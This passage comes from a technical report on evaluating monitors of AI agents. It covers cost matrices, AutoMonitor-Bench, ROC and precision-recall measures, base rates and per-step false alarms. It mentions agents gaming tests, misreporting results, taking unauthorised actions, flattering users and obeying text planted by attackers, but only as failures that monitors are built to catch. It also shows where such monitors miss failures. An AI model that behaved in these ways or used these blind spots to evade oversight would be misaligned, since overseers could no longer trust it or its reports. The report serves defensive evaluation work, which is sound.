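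Of the 244 alarms on failed sessions in the example, 166 have exactly the right class labels. Another 58 have A instead of B or B instead of A, or only one of them when both are present, but still trigger the right response. The other 20 lead to a wrong or incomplete response. Exact-set match for these alarms is therefore 68%, although 92% lead to the right response.

A cost matrix records such differences. Each row is a true class, each column is what the company does, and each cell is the cost of that outcome. The company might estimate the following costs in hours of work:

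| True class | Response for A and B | Response for C only | No alarm |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| C | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| No failure | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

If an alarm names classes from both groups, the company carries out both responses. For a session with two failures, it adds the hours for both. Multiplying the hours for each type of error by how often it occurs gives a total of 1,620 hours: 1,064 for missed failures, 498 for false alarms and 58 for wrong responses. On these figures, the company should work on recall before improving how accurately alarms name the classes.

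The result depends on the estimates, and a single total can hide a rare but disastrous failure. Confusing A with B also starts to matter if the company counts failures by class to decide what to fix in its agents. It should therefore keep the full matrix and apply the costs afterwards, so that it can recalculate them when its responses change.

### *AutoMonitor-Bench*

A benchmark can avoid the problem of overlapping labels by building each case around one known failure. Yang and colleagues did this for *AutoMonitor-Bench*, whose 3,010 samples form 1,505 pairs. Each pair has one request with two responses, one that misbehaves and one that doesn't. There are three categories:

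- Safety and permission violations (1,172 samples) include harmful answers and insecure code, paired with acceptable answers and secure versions of the same program.
- Sycophancy and bias (962) covers cases in which a hint pushes a model towards a wrong answer, such as a user claiming to be certain of it. The team kept a case only if the same model had answered correctly without the hint and then switched to the suggested answer.
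- Specification gaming (876) covers responses that exploit a loophole, such as being told that the system trusts the model's own report of whether the tests passed. Two reviewers had to agree that the response was gaming and not just poor work.

Pairing prevents a monitor from scoring well just by recognising suspicious requests, since every request also comes with a harmless response. It also lets evaluators calculate a false positive rate for each category, which the invented company couldn't do because its normal sessions belong to no class. However, the cases are less natural, because the team planted the hints and loopholes so that reviewers could verify the failures.

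The 22 monitors were 12 proprietary and 10 open models, mostly chosen for their low cost. Their miss rates ranged from under 10% to about 70%, and monitors that missed less tended to raise more false alarms (a correlation of −0.54). Yang and colleagues give a full breakdown for four of them. With a prompt that asked only for a yes or no, the miss rate and the false positive rate were:

| Monitor | Safety and permissions | Sycophancy and bias | Specification gaming |
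|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o-mini | 49% / 29% | 29% / 25% | 18% / 50% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1% / 47% | 33% / 21% | 10% / 65% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 6% / 40% | 24% / 18% | 21% / 55% |
| Qwen3-14B | 14% / 52% | 49% / 14% | 38% / 47% |

Yang and colleagues describe safety violations as the easiest category across the 22 monitors, based only on misses. DeepSeek-V3 missed 1% of the violations, but it also flagged 47% of the harmless responses. Subtracting the false positive rate from recall gives a rough measure of how well a monitor separates failures from harmless responses. By this measure, three of the four monitors separated sycophancy at least slightly better than safety violations, and three did worst on specification gaming. The low miss rates for safety violations therefore come partly from the monitors' tendency to flag this kind of material even when it is harmless.

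The overall rates also show why an evaluation should define its averages. The paper gives DeepSeek-V3 an overall miss rate of 17%. The unweighted mean of its miss rates in the three categories is 14.7%, and the mean weighted by category size is 13.8%, so the overall figure must come from some other weighting or set of cases.

Asking the monitor to quote evidence lowered the overall miss rate for all four models. It also raised false positives sharply for three of them, from 36% to 58% for Gemini-2.5-Flash. For Qwen3-14B, misses fell from 30% to 20% and false positives fell slightly, from 39% to 36%. Adding a few labelled examples to the prompt instead gave mixed results. Yang and colleagues conclude that changing the prompt mostly trades one kind of error for the other, which fits most of these results but not Qwen3-14B's.

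In the fine-tuning experiment, the team trained versions of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on different parts of the training data, which contained safety violations and sycophancy but no specification gaming. Gaming therefore served as the unfamiliar failure. The miss rates and false positive rates on four of the six test sets were:

| Training data | Insecure code | Sycophantic answers | Gaming in code | Gaming in answers |
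|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 59% / 29% | 54% / 5% | 49% / 35% | 33% / 11% |
| Insecure code | 0% / 3% | 57% / 2% | 86% / 6% | 47% / 0% |
| Sycophantic answers | 21% / 67% | 5% / 66% | 7% / 89% | 1% / 64% |
| All training data | 0% / 2% | 17% / 16% | 70% / 7% | 35% / 2% |

Training on insecure code almost solved that category but made the monitor miss far more gaming in code. Training on sycophantic answers made the monitor flag nearly everything, which made the training seem to help in every category but raised false positives to between 64% and 93% across the six test sets.

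The version trained on all the data is harder to judge. It missed 70% of gaming in code, up from 49%, which Yang and colleagues take as a failure to generalise. But its false positive rate on the same test set fell from 35% to 7%, so the gap between recall and false positive rate grew from 16 points to 23. For gaming in answers, the gap grew from 56 points to 63. The larger Qwen3-8B model showed the same pattern on gaming in code. Its misses rose from 43% to 78%, but its false positives fell from 47% to 1%, and the gap grew from 10 points to 21. Training on familiar failures may therefore have made these monitors less likely to flag anything unfamiliar, without making them worse at telling gaming from honest work. Used as they are, they would still miss most of the gaming in code, and yes-or-no verdicts can't show how much of it a lower threshold would catch.

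## What does an ROC curve show, and what does it hide?

A monitor that outputs only yes or no has one fixed trade-off between missed failures and false alarms, while a monitor that outputs scores has a different one at each threshold. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the trade-offs across all thresholds, with recall on the vertical axis and the false positive rate on the horizontal axis.

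### Building the curve

Suppose a monitor scores nine sessions, four with a failure and five without. The evaluator starts with a threshold above every score, so nothing raises an alarm and both rates are zero. Lowering the threshold past one session at a time gives these points:

| Score just passed | Session | Recall | False positive rate |
|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 0.9 | Failure | 25% | 0% |
| 0.8 | Failure | 50% | 0% |
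| 0.7 | Normal | 50% | 20% |
| 0.6 | Failure | 75% | 20% |
| 0.5 | Normal | 75% | 40% |
| 0.4 | Normal | 75% | 60% |
| 0.3 | Failure | 100% | 60% |
| 0.2 | Normal | 100% | 80% |
| 0.1 | Normal | 100% | 100% |

Each failure moves the curve up by a quarter, and each normal session moves it right by a fifth. A perfect monitor's curve would rise to 100% recall before moving right, while random scores would give roughly the diagonal.

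AUROC is the area under this curve. Each normal session adds a column one-fifth wide, and the column's height is the share of failures that score above that session. The heights here are 50%, 75%, 75%, 100% and 100%, so the area is their average, 0.80. Since each height is also the chance that a randomly chosen failure outscores that particular session, the average is the chance that a random failure outscores a random normal session. Counting pairs gives the same answer: the failure has the higher score in 16 of the 20 possible pairs. If ties can occur, each counts half:

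AUROC = P(failure scores higher) + ½ P(tie)

Hand and Till (2001), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Area Under the ROC Curve*, describe a shortcut for large datasets. The evaluator ranks all the scores from lowest to highest and adds up the ranks of the failures. With R for that sum, F for the number of failures and N for the number of normal cases:

AUROC = (R − F(F + 1)/2) / (F × N)

The failures in the example have ranks 3, 6, 8 and 9, which sum to R = 26, so the area is (26 − 10) / 20 = 0.80. Calculating the area from ranks avoids the error that can come from drawing a smoother curve through only some of the points, which typically makes the area too small.

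The ROC curve depends only on the order of the scores. Squaring every score in the example would leave the curve unchanged, so a high AUROC does not mean a score of 0.9 corresponds to a 90% chance of failure. AUROC also doesn't depend on prevalence, because each comparison is between one failure and one normal case.

A yes-or-no monitor also has an AUROC, but its curve has a single corner. The invented company's monitor has 61% recall and a 1% false positive rate, so its AUROC is (0.61 + 0.99) / 2 = 0.80, the same as its balanced accuracy. Davis and Goadrich (2006) point out in *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves* that choosing at random between two thresholds, with suitable odds, can reach any point on the line between their points on the curve. The company could therefore operate anywhere on the straight lines on either side of the corner.

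### Thresholds nobody would use

AUROC averages recall over every false positive rate from 0% to 100%. Most of that range is irrelevant to a company that can check only 1% of its normal sessions.

Two invented monitors, P and Q, have ROC curves made of straight lines. P's curve reaches 50% recall at a false positive rate of 1%, then rises slowly to the top right corner. Q's curve rises steadily to 90% recall at a false positive rate of 20%, then continues to the same corner. The curves cross at a false positive rate of about 12%.

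| Measure | Monitor P | Monitor Q |
|---|---:|---:|
| AUROC | 0.745 | 0.850 |
| Recall at a 1% false positive rate | 50% | 4.5% |
| Mean recall at false positive rates from 0% to 10% | 49.5% | 22.5% |
| Weighted AUROC | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Best product of recall and specificity | 0.495 | 0.72 |

At a 1% false positive rate, each monitor would raise 996 false alarms on the company's 100,000 sessions. P would catch 200 of the 400 failures and Q would catch 18, even though Q has a much higher AUROC. Hand and Till warn that AUROC does not account for ROC curves that cross.

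Real monitors can have a respectable AUROC and still raise many false alarms. In *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect wrong tool calls, such as those with an incorrect argument. For most of the models they analysed, AUROC was above 0.80 across most layers. But catching 90% of the errors meant flagging about 34% of the correct calls on average for models with 70 billion parameters, and 50% to 60% for models with about 8 billion.

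The other rows of the table describe ways to focus on the useful part of the curve. Partial AUC is the area up to a chosen false positive rate. Dividing it by the width of that range gives the mean recall in the third row. *Beyond Easy Wins* (Ayoobi, Shahriar and Mukherjee, 2025) proposes weighted AUROC for detectors of AI-written text. This measure uses the whole curve but halves the weight each time the false positive rate rises by five percentage points. It avoids a sharp cut-off, but someone still has to choose how fast the weight falls.

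Recall at a fixed false positive rate is the easiest measure to explain, and it matches the decision a company has to make. But it depends on a single point on the curve, so it can change a lot when a few normal cases have unusually high scores. An evaluator can also inflate it by choosing the threshold on the test data. Ayoobi and colleagues note that a detector in use needs a threshold set in advance, which may give a different false positive rate on new material.

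The last row comes from research on chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a monitor reads a model's written reasoning. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, studied how training changes what such a monitor can detect. They used a measure called g-mean², which they credit to earlier work by Guan and colleagues:

g-mean² = recall × specificity

Specificity is one minus the false positive rate. Its product with sensitivity is zero for a monitor that flags everything and for one that flags nothing, which makes the product useful for checking whether a model's reasoning reveals anything. Xiong and colleagues report a best average of 0.639 in their comparison of training data.

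The product of recall and specificity is harder to interpret as a measure of a working monitor. A score of 0.64 can mean 64% recall with no false alarms, or 80% recall with a 20% false positive rate, which would give the company 19,920 false alarms. The product gives equal weight to recall and specificity, which is why Q looks so much better than P in the table.

### Rankings and alarms in Gao's audit

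Gao audited how well AUROC predicts the usefulness of probes in four settings. In the first, the monitor had to recognise high-stakes requests. In the second, it had to predict whether a small Llama model would refuse a request, before the model wrote anything. In the third, which used AgentDojo, an agent had just received text planted by an attacker, and the monitor had to predict whether the agent would carry out the attacker's goal. In the fourth, the monitor had to predict task failure on ST-WebAgentBench, a benchmark of browser agents.

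In each setting, Gao compared a monitor based on visible information, a probe on the model's activations, and a combination of both. The visible information included the text and, in all but the high-stakes setting, forecasts from a larger language model. Gao set thresholds on separate calibration data for false alarm budgets of 5% and 10%, and locked them before computing the test results. Gao accepted a threshold only if the calibration data gave 95% confidence that the false alarm rate would stay within the budget, assuming that new cases resembled the calibration cases.

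ST-WebAgentBench had too few normal calibration cases for any threshold to qualify, so its monitors have an AUROC (0.874 for the probe) but no meaningful recall. In the other settings, the results for the 5% budget were:

| Setting and monitor | AUROC | Recall | False alarm rate on the test |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| High-stakes requests, visible information | 0.940 | 37.8% | 0.3% |
| High-stakes requests, combined | 0.957 | 64.2% | 0.7% |
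| Refusals, visible information | 0.899 | 61.3% | 4.7% |
| Refusals, combined | 0.935 | 71.9% | 2.4% |
| Hijacked agents, main probe | 0.803 | 5.3% | 0% |

The monitor missed more than a third of the high-stakes requests despite an AUROC of 0.957, partly because its threshold was cautious. With only 69 normal requests for calibration, the rule had to set the threshold at the highest score among them, and the false alarm rate on the test was well under 1%. Recall at a 5% false positive rate would probably be higher than the 64.2% measured here.

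The same two rows also show that AUROC can hide an improvement. Adding activations raised AUROC by less than 0.02 but raised recall by 26 percentage points (95% interval 15 to 43).

A secondary AgentDojo probe that averaged activations over the whole prompt had an AUROC of 0.922, but at the 5% budget it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the attacker's goal. Gao calculated the AUROC over single attempts but counted catches by case. Each case contained up to ten attempts, and an alarm on any unsafe one would have counted as a catch. The probe also raised no false alarms, so its threshold must have been at least as high as every score in the test. A low enough threshold would have caught at least one case, so the zero doesn't show that the probe ranked all 38 badly. But a company using that probe at that threshold would have had no protection.

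Gao also found a case in which a probe became more useful as its AUROC fell. Training the refusal probe to maximise partial AUC, for false positive rates up to 10%, lowered its AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918. At the 10% budget, recall rose from 77.8% to 81.1% and false alarms fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. Gao calls this exploratory because the test results were already known. A similar attempt for the 5% budget failed, lowering recall from 71.9% to 57.4%. The experiment shows that choosing the probe with the higher AUROC can be a mistake, but it's weak evidence for training probes on partial AUC.

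### What happens when an evaluator pools failure groups

AUROC can also hide a group of failures that the monitor hardly detects. Suppose every failure belongs to exactly one group, and the evaluator compares all the groups with the same normal cases. Picking a random failure is then the same as picking a group, with a chance equal to its share of the failures, and picking a random failure from that group. The pooled AUROC is therefore a weighted average:

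pooled AUROC = w₁ × AUROC₁ + w₂ × AUROC₂ + …

where each w is a group's share of all failures. If 90% of the failures have an AUROC of 0.99 and the other 10% have an AUROC of 0.60, the pooled figure is 0.891 + 0.060 = 0.951. An AUROC of 0.60 is only a little better than guessing. Even if the monitor ranked the smaller group at random, the pooled AUROC would be 0.941.

The weights in the pooled AUROC depend on how the evaluator collected the failures, so the same monitor will get a higher AUROC on a benchmark with many easy failures than on one with few. A table of AUROCs for each group lets readers recalculate the pooled figure for the mix of failures they expect.

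The sum is wrong when labels overlap, because a session with two labels counts in two groups. The invented company's monitor has an AUROC of 0.909 for unauthorised actions (class A), 0.780 for false reports (B) and 0.662 for gaming a test (C). These classes contain 210, 200 and 90 of the 400 failed sessions, so their shares add up to 125%. Using those shares as weights gives a pooled AUROC of 1.016, which is above the maximum of 1. Dividing by the 500 labels instead gives 0.813, which is above the true 0.80 for the same reason that the micro average was above any-failure recall.

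The sum works again if the company splits the sessions by combination of classes:

| Failure classes in the session | Share of failures | AUROC |
|---|---:|---:|
| A only | 37.5% | 0.895 |
| B only | 25% | 0.695 |
| C only | 12.5% | 0.595 |
| A and B | 15% | 0.945 |
| B and C | 10% | 0.745 |
| All failures | 100% | 0.800 |

### Recognising the task instead of the failure

The weighted average assumes that every group of failures is compared with the same normal cases. If an evaluation pools several types of task, each with its own failures and normal runs, many of the pairs used to compute the AUROC match a failure in one type of task with a normal run in another. A monitor can rank those pairs correctly just by giving higher scores to riskier types of task.

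Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026), in *SAFETYDRIFT*, provide figures that show how large this effect could be. They ran an agent based on Claude Sonnet on 40 simulated tasks and recorded 357 runs. Their monitor tracks how sensitive the data was that the agent has read, the most powerful kind of tool it has used, and whether its actions are reversible. It then looks up the estimated chance of a violation within the next few steps, using a separate table for each type of task. The rates of violation differed enormously:

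| Type of task | Runs | Runs with a violation | Rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Code debugging | 67 | 2 | 3% |
| System administration | 90 | 4 | 4% |
| Data handling | 100 | 80 | 80% |
| Research and communication | 100 | 100 | 100% |

The following is an inference from these counts, not a result that Dhodapkar and Pishori report. Suppose a score depends only on the type of task, with riskier types scored higher. Its pooled AUROC would be about 0.958, but its AUROC within any one type would be exactly 0.5, because every run of that type would have the same score. The pooled figure is so high because only 6.5% of the pairs compare a violation with a safe run of the same type.

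The same reasoning applies to the monitor's alarms. On 72 test runs, the monitor detected 94.7% of violations and flagged 11.8% of safe runs. The test set has nearly the same mix of tasks and violations as the whole dataset, so flagging every data-handling and communication task, and nothing else, would also catch about 36 of the 38 violations (94.7%) and flag about 4 of the 34 safe runs (11.8%).

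Despite the match, the monitor may do more than recognise the task. It could have reached the same totals by flagging different runs, and it uses the agent's actions to decide when to raise an alarm. But Dhodapkar and Pishori compared it with keyword matching and two LLM judges, which had no table of risks for each task type. A rule based only on task type would have been a more demanding comparison.

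Their labels may add to the problem. Fixed rules based on tools and file sensitivity labelled 85% of the steps. These rules can't check whether an agent removed private data from an email before sending it, so some runs with a "violation" may have been harmless. Every communication run counts as a violation, so that type has no safe runs and its AUROC can't be calculated. Code debugging has only two violations. Data handling, with 80 violations and 20 safe runs, is the only type where a separate AUROC would be reasonably informative.

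The probes for tool-call errors may have a milder version of the same problem. In the data that Yeats and colleagues used, Llama-3.3-70B got about 96% of single Python calls right but only 58% of Java calls and 76% of JavaScript calls. By the same kind of calculation, a score based only on which part of the benchmark a call came from would have an AUROC of about 0.79. Activations very likely reveal the programming language, so a probe could get much of the way to 0.80 without detecting errors. Yeats and colleagues tested whether probes trained on some types of error could detect others, and many had an AUROC above 0.75. This is some evidence for a general error signal, but a probe that simply gave Java calls higher error scores could also do well if both sets of errors were concentrated in Java.

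Knowing which tasks are risky helps a company decide where to use a monitor. Once it has decided, it needs the monitor to separate bad runs from good ones within a task, so an evaluation should report AUROC for each type of task that has enough of both.

### One AUROC for several classes

The measures so far use a single score for suspicion. Some monitors give a separate score for each failure class, and Hand and Till extended AUROC to such cases. For classes A and B, the evaluator calculates two probabilities:

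1. The chance that a random A session has a higher A score than a random B session.
2. The chance that a random B session has a higher B score than a random A session.

The average of the two values measures how well the monitor separates A from B. Their measure, M, is the plain mean of these averages over all c(c − 1)/2 pairs of classes, where c is the number of classes.

M weights every pair of classes equally, so a class with ten cases counts as much as one with a thousand. This protects rare classes, but M also combines how well a monitor detects failures with how well it tells them apart. With classes A, B, C and "normal", only three of the six pairs include normal sessions. A monitor could therefore score 0.75 either by separating every failure from every normal session without being able to tell the failure classes apart, or by naming failures perfectly without being able to distinguish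 them from normal sessions. An evaluator who reports M should also report the score for each pair, or at least for the pairs that include normal sessions.

Like the ordinary multi-class confusion matrix, M requires each case to belong to exactly one class. Suppose a session belongs to both A and B, and the monitor correctly gives it a high score for each. When M compares the session, as an A case, with the B sessions, it counts the high B score as an error. The company could treat each combination as a separate class, but it would then have six classes and 15 pairs, ten of which would compare failures only with other failures, and the monitor would need a separate score for each combination. If classes overlap, it's simpler to report one AUROC per class, using that class's score to compare its sessions with those that contain no failure.

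### The dispute over precision-recall curves

A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall at each threshold. Many researchers prefer it to an ROC curve when failures are rare. Davis and Goadrich explain that when there are many normal cases, a large increase in false alarms barely changes the false positive rate, so an ROC curve can look excellent while most alarms are false. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, argue that ROC plots of imbalanced data mislead readers who misinterpret specificity. For example, a detector with 99% specificity still gives the invented company 996 false alarms and 244 true ones.

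For a fixed dataset, though, the ROC and precision-recall curves contain the same information. Davis and Goadrich proved that each point on one curve matches a point on the other with the same confusion matrix, except where recall is zero. They also proved that if one monitor's curve is at least as high as another's everywhere in one plot, it is in the other plot too.

It matters when the curves cross and someone reduces each to its area. Davis and Goadrich give an example with 20 positive cases and 2,000 negative ones:

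| | Area under the ROC curve | Area under the precision-recall curve |
|---|---:|---:|
| Curve I | 0.813 | 0.514 |
| Curve II | 0.875 | 0.038 |

The detector behind Curve I ranks over half of the positive cases near the top and ranks the rest poorly, much like Monitor P. An evaluator who chose by AUROC would pick the detector behind Curve II.

The area under a precision-recall curve is also easier to get wrong. Precision doesn't change in a straight line between two thresholds, so joining the points with straight lines can overestimate the area. In an extreme example from Davis and Goadrich, with only one measured point, this method gave an area of 0.50, but the correct area was 0.031.

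McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, dispute the common claim that the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) is the better measure whenever positive cases are rare. They start by writing the two areas in the same form. If t is a threshold placed at the score of a random failure, then

AUROC = 1 − mean of FPR(t)

AUPRC = 1 − (share of normal cases) × mean of [FPR(t) / alarm rate(t)]

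FPR is the false positive rate, and the alarm rate is the share of all cases that score above the threshold t. Few cases score above a high threshold, so dividing by the alarm rate gives false alarms there more weight, whereas AUROC weights all false alarms equally.

The nine sessions from the start of this section show the difference. The monitor ranks a normal session at 0.7 just above a failure at 0.6, and a normal session at 0.4 just above a failure at 0.3. Swapping either pair raises AUROC from 0.80 to 0.85. AUPRC, calculated as the mean precision at the four failures' scores, rises from 0.83 to 0.89 if the higher pair is swapped, but only to 0.85 if the lower pair is. McDermott and colleagues prove that, in general, AUPRC rewards correcting higher-scoring mistakes more. The choice between AUROC and AUPRC should therefore depend on which mistakes matter, not just on how rare failures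 are.

They also found that choosing models by AUPRC can favour groups in which positive cases are more common. In a simulation with positive rates of 5% and 1%, they repeatedly shuffled the scores slightly and kept the best version. Selecting by AUROC improved the ranking in both groups, while selecting by AUPRC improved it in the 5% group and worsened it in the 1% group. On four real datasets, the results were mixed when the groups had similar positive rates, and the bias grew as the rates moved apart. None of these datasets concerned AI monitors, but positive rates differ far more between the task types in *SAFETYDRIFT* than they did between the simulated groups. A developer who tuned a monitor on such data by AUPRC might make it better on communication tasks but worse on system administration tasks.

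McDermott and colleagues recommend AUROC for comparing models without a particular use in mind and when misses do serious harm. They recommend AUPRC when false positives are expensive and fairness between groups is not a concern, as when choosing a few molecules for costly laboratory tests. They searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that claimed AUPRC was better for imbalanced data. Of these, 144 cited Davis and Goadrich, who recommended the precision-recall curve but never said that the area under it should replace AUROC.

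The advice about harmful misses assumes that the user will choose a low threshold and accept many false alarms. This suits cancer screening, the example given, better than it suits many AI monitors. A missed failure may do a company great harm even though it has only enough staff to check 1% of its sessions. The company then has to use a high threshold, where AUROC is a poor guide to recall. AUPRC also averages over lower thresholds, which flag more sessions than the staff can check. Recall when 1% of sessions are flagged is more useful for the company's decision than AUROC or AUPRC.

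Despite this criticism, a precision-recall curve is worth showing, because the company also needs to know what fraction of its alarms will be real. But precision depends on prevalence, so a curve from a test set in which half the sessions contain failures would greatly overstate the precision the company could expect in use.

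## How many alarms are true when failures are rare?

The invented company's monitor raised 1,240 alarms on 100,000 sessions, 244 on sessions with a failure and 996 on normal ones. Its precision is therefore 244 / 1,240, or 19.7%, and reviewers find nothing wrong in about four of every five sessions they check. Most alarms are false because a 1% false positive rate on 99,600 normal sessions produces more alarms than 61% recall on 400 sessions with a failure.

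### Deriving precision from prevalence

If π is the prevalence, failures that raise an alarm make up π × recall of all sessions. Normal sessions that raise one make up (1 − π) × false positive rate. Precision is the first share divided by the sum of both:

precision = π × recall / [π × recall + (1 − π) × false positive rate]

For the company this is 0.00244 / (0.00244 + 0.00996), again 19.7%. On a test set in which half the sessions contain a failure, the same monitor would have a precision of 98.4%. If only 40 of the company's 100,000 sessions contained a failure, its precision would be 2.4%.

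The formula assumes that recall and the false positive rate stay the same as failures become rarer. If failures in deployment are also harder to spot than those in the test set, recall will fall and precision will be even lower than the formula predicts.

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) applied this calculation to software that searches computer logs for break-ins. His example is a small office network that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records, so 2 in 100,000 records belong to an intrusion. A detector that caught all of these records and wrongly flagged 1 in 100,000 harmless ones would have a precision of about two-thirds. Lowering its recall to 70% would reduce precision to 58%. Keeping full recall but raising the false positive rate to 1 in 1,000 would reduce precision much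 further, to about 2%.

Axelsson concluded that evaluators should compare false alarms with the number of intrusions they expect, not with the number of harmless events. The company's 1% false positive rate amounts to about 2.5 false alarms for every failure that occurs. Several detectors in the studies he reviewed had false positive rates 10 to 1,000 times higher than his example required, although the best came close.

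His view of how many false alarms people will tolerate has weaker support. He found no experiments with security staff, so he relied on studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills. He inferred from these that most people stop trusting an alarm that is wrong half the time. Reviewers who can dismiss a false alarm in seconds may tolerate more of them.

When failures are rare, the absence of an alarm also adds little evidence that a session contains no failure. Of the company's sessions without an alarm, 99.8% contain no failure, compared with 99.6% of all its sessions.

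### The same result with likelihood ratios

The formula is simpler in terms of odds:

odds of a failure after an alarm = odds before × (recall / false positive rate)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. The company's odds before an alarm are 1 to 249 and its monitor's ratio is 61, so the odds after an alarm are 61 to 249, which is again a probability of 19.7%.

For half the alarms to be true, the ratio must equal the odds against a failure. That means 19 at a prevalence of 5%, 99 at 1%, and 249 for the company. In *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, Pollanen (2026) used this requirement to criticise tools that predict violent re-arrest among defendants awaiting trial. Usually 2% to 5% of these defendants are re-arrested for violence, and he puts the tools' ratios at roughly 2 to 6, so most of their "high risk" labels are wrong.

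Pollanen also proved that recalibrating a score can't solve the problem, because a rescaling that keeps the cases in the same order doesn't change the likelihood ratios. The company would instead need a score that better separates failures from normal sessions. Perfect recall at the current false positive rate would raise precision only to 28.7%, but cutting the false positive rate to 0.245% at the current recall would raise precision to 50%.

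A second monitor could check the alarms from the first. If the two made independent mistakes, their ratios would multiply, and a second monitor with a ratio of only 10 would raise precision to 71%. In practice, a harmless session that sets off one monitor is more likely to set off another, so the gain would probably be smaller.

### Precision in tests of hijacked agents

Most published evaluations of agent monitors use test sets in which failures are common. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations of detectors for hijacked or otherwise anomalous agents. In the test sets that contained both normal and failure cases, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the cases. None of the evaluations varied that share. The audit was not a systematic review, so it may have missed some evaluations.

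The team then ran its own tests on AgentDrift, a synthetic benchmark of agents working with email, banking, the web, code and medical records. The main test set had 831 hijacked sessions and 825 others. Of the others, 600 were ordinary and 225 were hard negatives. For the detectors they trained, the researchers set each threshold to flag 80% of the attacks in the training data. For AlignmentCheck, they used its own decision rule. They then calculated precision at several assumed attack rates:

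| Detector | AUROC | Recall | False positive rate | Precision at a 2% attack rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Logistic regression on tool counts and behaviour | 0.879 | 77.1% | 19.2% | 7.6% |
| Recurrent network on tool sequence and behaviour | 0.936 | 68.2% | 4.5% | 23.8% |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 70B | 0.856 | 84.7% | 22.1% | 7.3% |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.817 | 87.4% | 31.3% | 5.4% |

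On the test set, about 80% of the logistic regression's alarms were true. At a 2% attack rate, it would raise 12 false alarms for every true one, and at 0.1%, 0.4% of its alarms would be true. A classifier that read the full text of each session flagged none of the 825 negatives, but largely because the benchmark's generator had worded attacked and harmless sessions differently.

The 2% is an assumption, not a measured rate of hijacking. The team considered rates from 1% to 10%, and the test set was too small for lower ones. The precision figures are therefore worked examples, and a security team would need to substitute its own estimate of the hijacking rate.

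### The mix of normal cases

Precision also depends on which normal cases the evaluator includes. At the same threshold, the logistic regression flagged 11.8% of ordinary sessions and 38.7% of hard negatives. If h is the share of hard negatives among the normal sessions, the overall rate is

false positive rate = (1 − h) × ordinary rate + h × hard-negative rate

Hard negatives made up 27% of the benchmark's benign sessions, which gives the overall false positive rate of 19.2% in the table. At a 2% attack rate, precision would be 0.117 if all benign sessions were ordinary, 0.076 with the benchmark's mix, and 0.039 if all were hard negatives. The mix of benign sessions can therefore change precision by a factor of three with the same attack rate, detector and threshold.

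A company whose agents do unusual but legitimate work may have many more hard negatives than one whose agents answer routine emails. An evaluation should therefore report a false positive rate for each kind of normal case, so that a company can weight the rates by its own mix of cases.

The logistic regression flagged 21.8% of sessions in which an attacker tried and failed to hijack the agent. These alarms are false if the monitor is meant to find only successful hijacks, but a security team might also want to know about the attempts. Abbasi and colleagues rightly scored these sessions separately, so readers can decide whether to count the alarms as false.

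### Prevalence-weighted average precision

*Master your Metrics with Calibration* (Siblini, Fréry and colleagues, 2019) proposed calculating precision at a fixed reference prevalence to make precision-recall results from different test sets comparable. To get the weighted average precision, an evaluator multiplies each increase in recall, from the highest threshold to the lowest, by the precision at the reference prevalence and adds up the results.

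The nine sessions used earlier to build a ROC curve make a small example. The monitor reaches the four failures at false positive rates of 0%, 0%, 20% and 60%:

| Recall | False positive rate | Precision in the test set | Precision at 2% prevalence |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 25% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 75% | 20% | 75% | 7.1% |
| 100% | 60% | 57.1% | 3.3% |
| **Average precision** | | **0.83** | **0.53** |

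AUROC is 0.80 in both cases. Even the 0.53 is too high, because five normal sessions are too few to distinguish a false positive rate of zero from one of several per cent.

An evaluator could instead discard failures at random until they made up 2% of the test set. Siblini and colleagues confirmed on credit card fraud data that this gives similar results to weighting on average, but it wastes labelled failures, and the results vary slightly with each random sample. When Abbasi and colleagues used this method in an earlier version of their study, the uncertainty interval for the logistic regression was about 2.5 times as wide as with weighting.

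At a 2% attack rate, their logistic regression had a weighted average precision of 0.232 and their recurrent network 0.382, compared with about 0.02 for random scores. The measure is useful for comparing monitors, or for tracking one monitor as the failure rate changes from month to month. The reference prevalence should be close to the expected failure rate. In tests by Siblini and colleagues on four highly imbalanced datasets, setting it to 50% made the measure rank models more like AUROC than like ordinary average precision. Weighted average precision averages over many thresholds, so a company also needs to know the precision at the threshold it will use.

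### Steps, sessions and repeated chances of a false alarm

False alarms on single steps accumulate over a session. If a monitor wrongly flags each harmless step with probability p, and its errors on the n steps are independent, then

false positive rate per session = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With a 5% rate per step, the 40.1% for ten steps compares with 22.6% for five and 64.2% for twenty.

Steps in one session are rarely independent, since an odd but legitimate task can look suspicious throughout. Gao gives bounds that hold for any kind of dependence:

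p ≤ false positive rate per session ≤ min(1, n × p)

If a session has ten steps, each with a 5% false alarm rate, then between 5% and 50% of normal sessions will have at least one false alarm. The rate is 5% if the same sessions trigger an alarm at every step, and 50% if no session has more than one false alarm. More data on single steps can't narrow this range, so the evaluator has to count whole sessions, for example by taking the highest step score in each normal session and setting the threshold on those values.

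The right unit for counting alarms depends on what an alarm does. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) counts a safe output as a false alarm if the monitor flags it at any step, which makes sense if the first flag stops the output. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tested a probe for calls in which an agent leaks information, and found that its alarms clustered within episodes. The alarm rate per call determines the workload if each flag sends one call to a reviewer, but the rate per episode matters if a flag halts the agent. The threshold set for halting was stricter and caught only 26% of leaking episodes by their first leak, far fewer than the threshold set per call.

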